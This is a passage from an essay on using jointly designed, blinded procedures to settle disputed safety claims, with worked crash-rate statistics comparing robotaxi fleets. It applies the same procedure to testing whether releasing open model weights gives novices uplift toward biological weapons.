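Crash counts vary by luck, and a larger count varies more. Taking the square root removes this complication, because the square root of a count has a standard deviation of about 1/2 whatever the crash rate. The difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.71. The true difference has to be 2.8 times that size, where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. If each fleet drives *T* million miles, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the two crash rates, then:

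*T* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [2(√λ₁ − √λ₂)²] = 3.92 / (√2.0 − √1.5)² ≈ 109

Each fleet therefore needs to drive about 109 million miles. The camera-only fleet would have about 218 crashes over that distance and the other about 164, for a total of roughly 380. Columbia University rounds 3.92 up to 4, which gives 111 million miles. The formulas from Gu, Ng and colleagues in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* give about 110 million, so the answer hardly depends on the method. All three calculations assume that crashes happen independently. If one bad software release caused a cluster of crashes, the study would need more miles.

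A study of this size could also produce evidence against the multi-sensor side. If both fleets had a true rate of 2.0 crashes per million miles, the 95% interval would typically run from about 17% fewer crashes to 21% more, which would rule out a 25% advantage.

The required number of crashes stays near 380 at every severity, so rarer crashes require far more driving. The last three rows use Waymo's reported rates as the higher of the two.

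| Crashes counted | Higher rate per million miles | Miles per fleet to detect a rate 25% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable (invented rate) | 2.0 | 109 million |
| Any injury | 0.67 | About 330 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | About 750 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | About 20 billion |

Large differences take far fewer miles to detect. If one fleet had 2.0 crashes per million miles and the other had 1.0, about 23 million miles per fleet would be enough to detect the difference.

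Tesla's 10 million miles fall far short of the 109 million needed, even if every one was driverless. If all of Waymo's 271 million miles were comparable, Tesla would still need about 68 million. But most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, and the only area in those states for which Waymo publishes mileage is Austin, where it had driven 21 million miles by June 2026. That is too few for the study to reach 80% power, however far Tesla drives there, because Waymo would need about 55 million miles even if Tesla's rate were known perfectly.

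The insurer could instead compare each fleet with human drivers in its own cities, and then compare the two results. That would include more miles, but it would also raise all the disputes about the human baseline. For now, the insurer can't detect a 25% difference from the two fleets' records, though it might be able to detect a much larger one.

### Hiding names and the name-swap check

Before anyone judges whether a crash was police-reportable, an assistant removes the company's name, the car's model and any other detail that identifies the fleet. Some reviewers will still guess the company, since "remote operator" might suggest Tesla and a damaged roof sensor would suggest Waymo. The procedure therefore also needs a test of the reviewers.

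The assistant takes 200 crash descriptions that could plausibly have come from either fleet and makes two versions of each, identical except that one names the camera-only company and the other names its competitor. Two reviewers judge each crash, each seeing a different version assigned at random. Reviewers sometimes disagree for ordinary reasons, so which company the disagreements favor is better evidence of loyalty than how many there are.

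Suppose the two reviewers disagree about 30 of the 200 crashes. If the harsher judgement goes with each company's name 15 times, the reviewers are inconsistent but show no sign of favouring either company. If it goes with the camera-only company's name 24 times and its competitor's 6 times, they are probably harder on the camera-only company, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 700 tries. The organisers should also report results separately for reviewers who favour each camp, because opposite biases can cancel out in the total.

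AI reviewers need the same check, because changing the company name sometimes changed the ratings from the model that Jang used. The model responded much more reliably to changes in the facts, and adding an injury, an airbag deployment or a police visit raised its rating in 94% to 100% of cases. A reviewer who marks every crash as minor would pass a name-swap check, so the check should also include a few factual changes like these.

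If the reviewers fail, the organisers can replace them, or add a second group with the opposite sympathies and publish both sets of results.

### Running the analysis and setting a review date

Analysts from both sides then receive the same classified file and write their own code for the agreed calculation. If their answers differ, one of them has made a mistake or the plan was ambiguous, and they can find out which before publishing. Each side may also add one analysis of its own, labelled as such. This gives each side a chance to raise something the plan missed, without letting it try 50 versions and publish the best.

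The final report should show how much each remaining disagreement affects the result. If the sides still disagree about borderline crashes, for instance, it can give the result with and without those crashes. An objection that would reduce a 30% difference to 28% deserves much less attention than one that would eliminate it.

The review date has to account for software updates. A fleet may go through several versions while it drives 109 million miles, so the result is an average across versions, some of which are no longer in use. The two sides could agree to review the result again after another 100 million miles, or sooner if either company changes its sensors or replaces its driving software.

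### The same procedure for an open-weight release

Now suppose a developer wants to publish a capable model's weights, and people disagree about whether it would help novices make a biological weapon.

| Step | What it would involve | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and decision | Access to the model at least doubles the share of novices who complete a harmless laboratory task; the developer must decide whether to publish | Works only if both sides accept the task as a substitute for real attacks |
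| Results that change minds | Opponents accept publication if a trial rules out a doubling; supporters accept a delay if it finds one | Can't settle disagreements about concentrated power |
| Baseline and threshold | Internet only, and the best open model already available | The second baseline may change before the trial ends |
| Raw records | Transcripts, scores and the methods testers used to draw out the model's ability | Publishing some of them could help attackers |
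| Hidden names | Graders don't know which participants used the model | Works well |
| Shared analysis | Both sides analyse the results and try to get the most out of the model | Attackers may later find better methods |
| Review date | Both sides reconsider when new evidence arrives | Fails completely once the weights are public |

The task has to stand in for real attacks because they are too rare to show whether a model has changed their rate. Suppose publishing a model doubled the number of serious attacks from one every ten years to one every five. By the formula used for the robotaxis, detecting the change would take about 230 years of observation with the model and another 230 without it. A laboratory trial is feasible, though it would still need hundreds of participants. But somebody then has to judge how much a better score in the laboratory would increase the danger outside it,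 and political loyalties could again influence that judgement.

Developers can partly fix the last step by holding the review before the irreversible decision. A company could first offer the model through its own service, set a date to examine the trial results and any signs of misuse, and publish the weights only after that. Supporters of openness would have to wait longer for the weights. The trial also wouldn't show what people can do only with the weights, such as retraining the model to remove its safeguards, so testers would have to try that themselves during the waiting period. After publication, a review can still improve defences and inform the decision about the next model.

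### The objection that it manufactures balance

A serious objection is that if one side is right, giving both an equal part in the process could make a settled question look open. A company with a bad safety record would gain from years of negotiation over definitions, and news reports might give both sides' closing statements equal space.

The procedure applies the same rules to both sides, but the result can still be completely one-sided. The insurers' recount, for example, came out heavily in Waymo's favour even though it resolved doubtful cases against the automated cars. Someone who is right should benefit from a test that opponents helped design, because those opponents will find the result harder to dismiss.

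Two limits would reduce the risk of false balance. A claim should go through the procedure only if existing evidence leaves it in real doubt. The claim that FSD was "8.5 times safer" on European highways, calculated from zero collisions, could be settled by checking the arithmetic. The organisers should also decide at the start what happens while the work goes on, so that neither side gains by stalling. For example, a regulator might cap the size of a robotaxi fleet until its owner supplies the mileage, with the cap lifting automatically if the regulator misses its own deadline.

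### When a company refuses the data

Companies can refuse to hand over records, often without consequence, and refusing may even help them. Waymo publishes its mileage, so critics can recalculate its crash rate and look for mistakes. A company that publishes nothing gives critics less to attack. If people treat missing records as neutral, they give companies that hide their records an advantage over those that publish them.

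The best response is to give a claim no credit until its owner supplies the records, without concluding that the opposite is true. Analysts can also calculate the result under the best and worst assumptions about the missing data. In February 2026, Tesla's Austin service had 14 reported crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, but the public didn't know how many were serious enough to count under Tesla's own benchmark of 4.4 crashes per million miles for average drivers. The comparable rate could have been anywhere from zero to 17.5, so the public couldn't yet tell whether the cars were better or worse than average. The crash descriptions that Electrek and others examined in May lowered the upper limit to about 7.5, which was still above the benchmark and so didn't settle the question.

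Some institutions can put pressure on companies that refuse to disclose their records. NHTSA could require companies to report mileage along with crashes. Insurers, airports and states that issue permits could require the same records as a condition of doing business. A company worried about competitors seeing its records could give them to an independent analyst who publishes only the agreed results, which would address most of Tesla's objection to disclosure.

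Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer refuse outside testing, because anyone with enough computing power can test the model without permission. Before publication, when tests could still affect the decision to publish, outsiders depend on the developer for access. A government that wants independent tests of the most capable models would therefore have to secure access before release.
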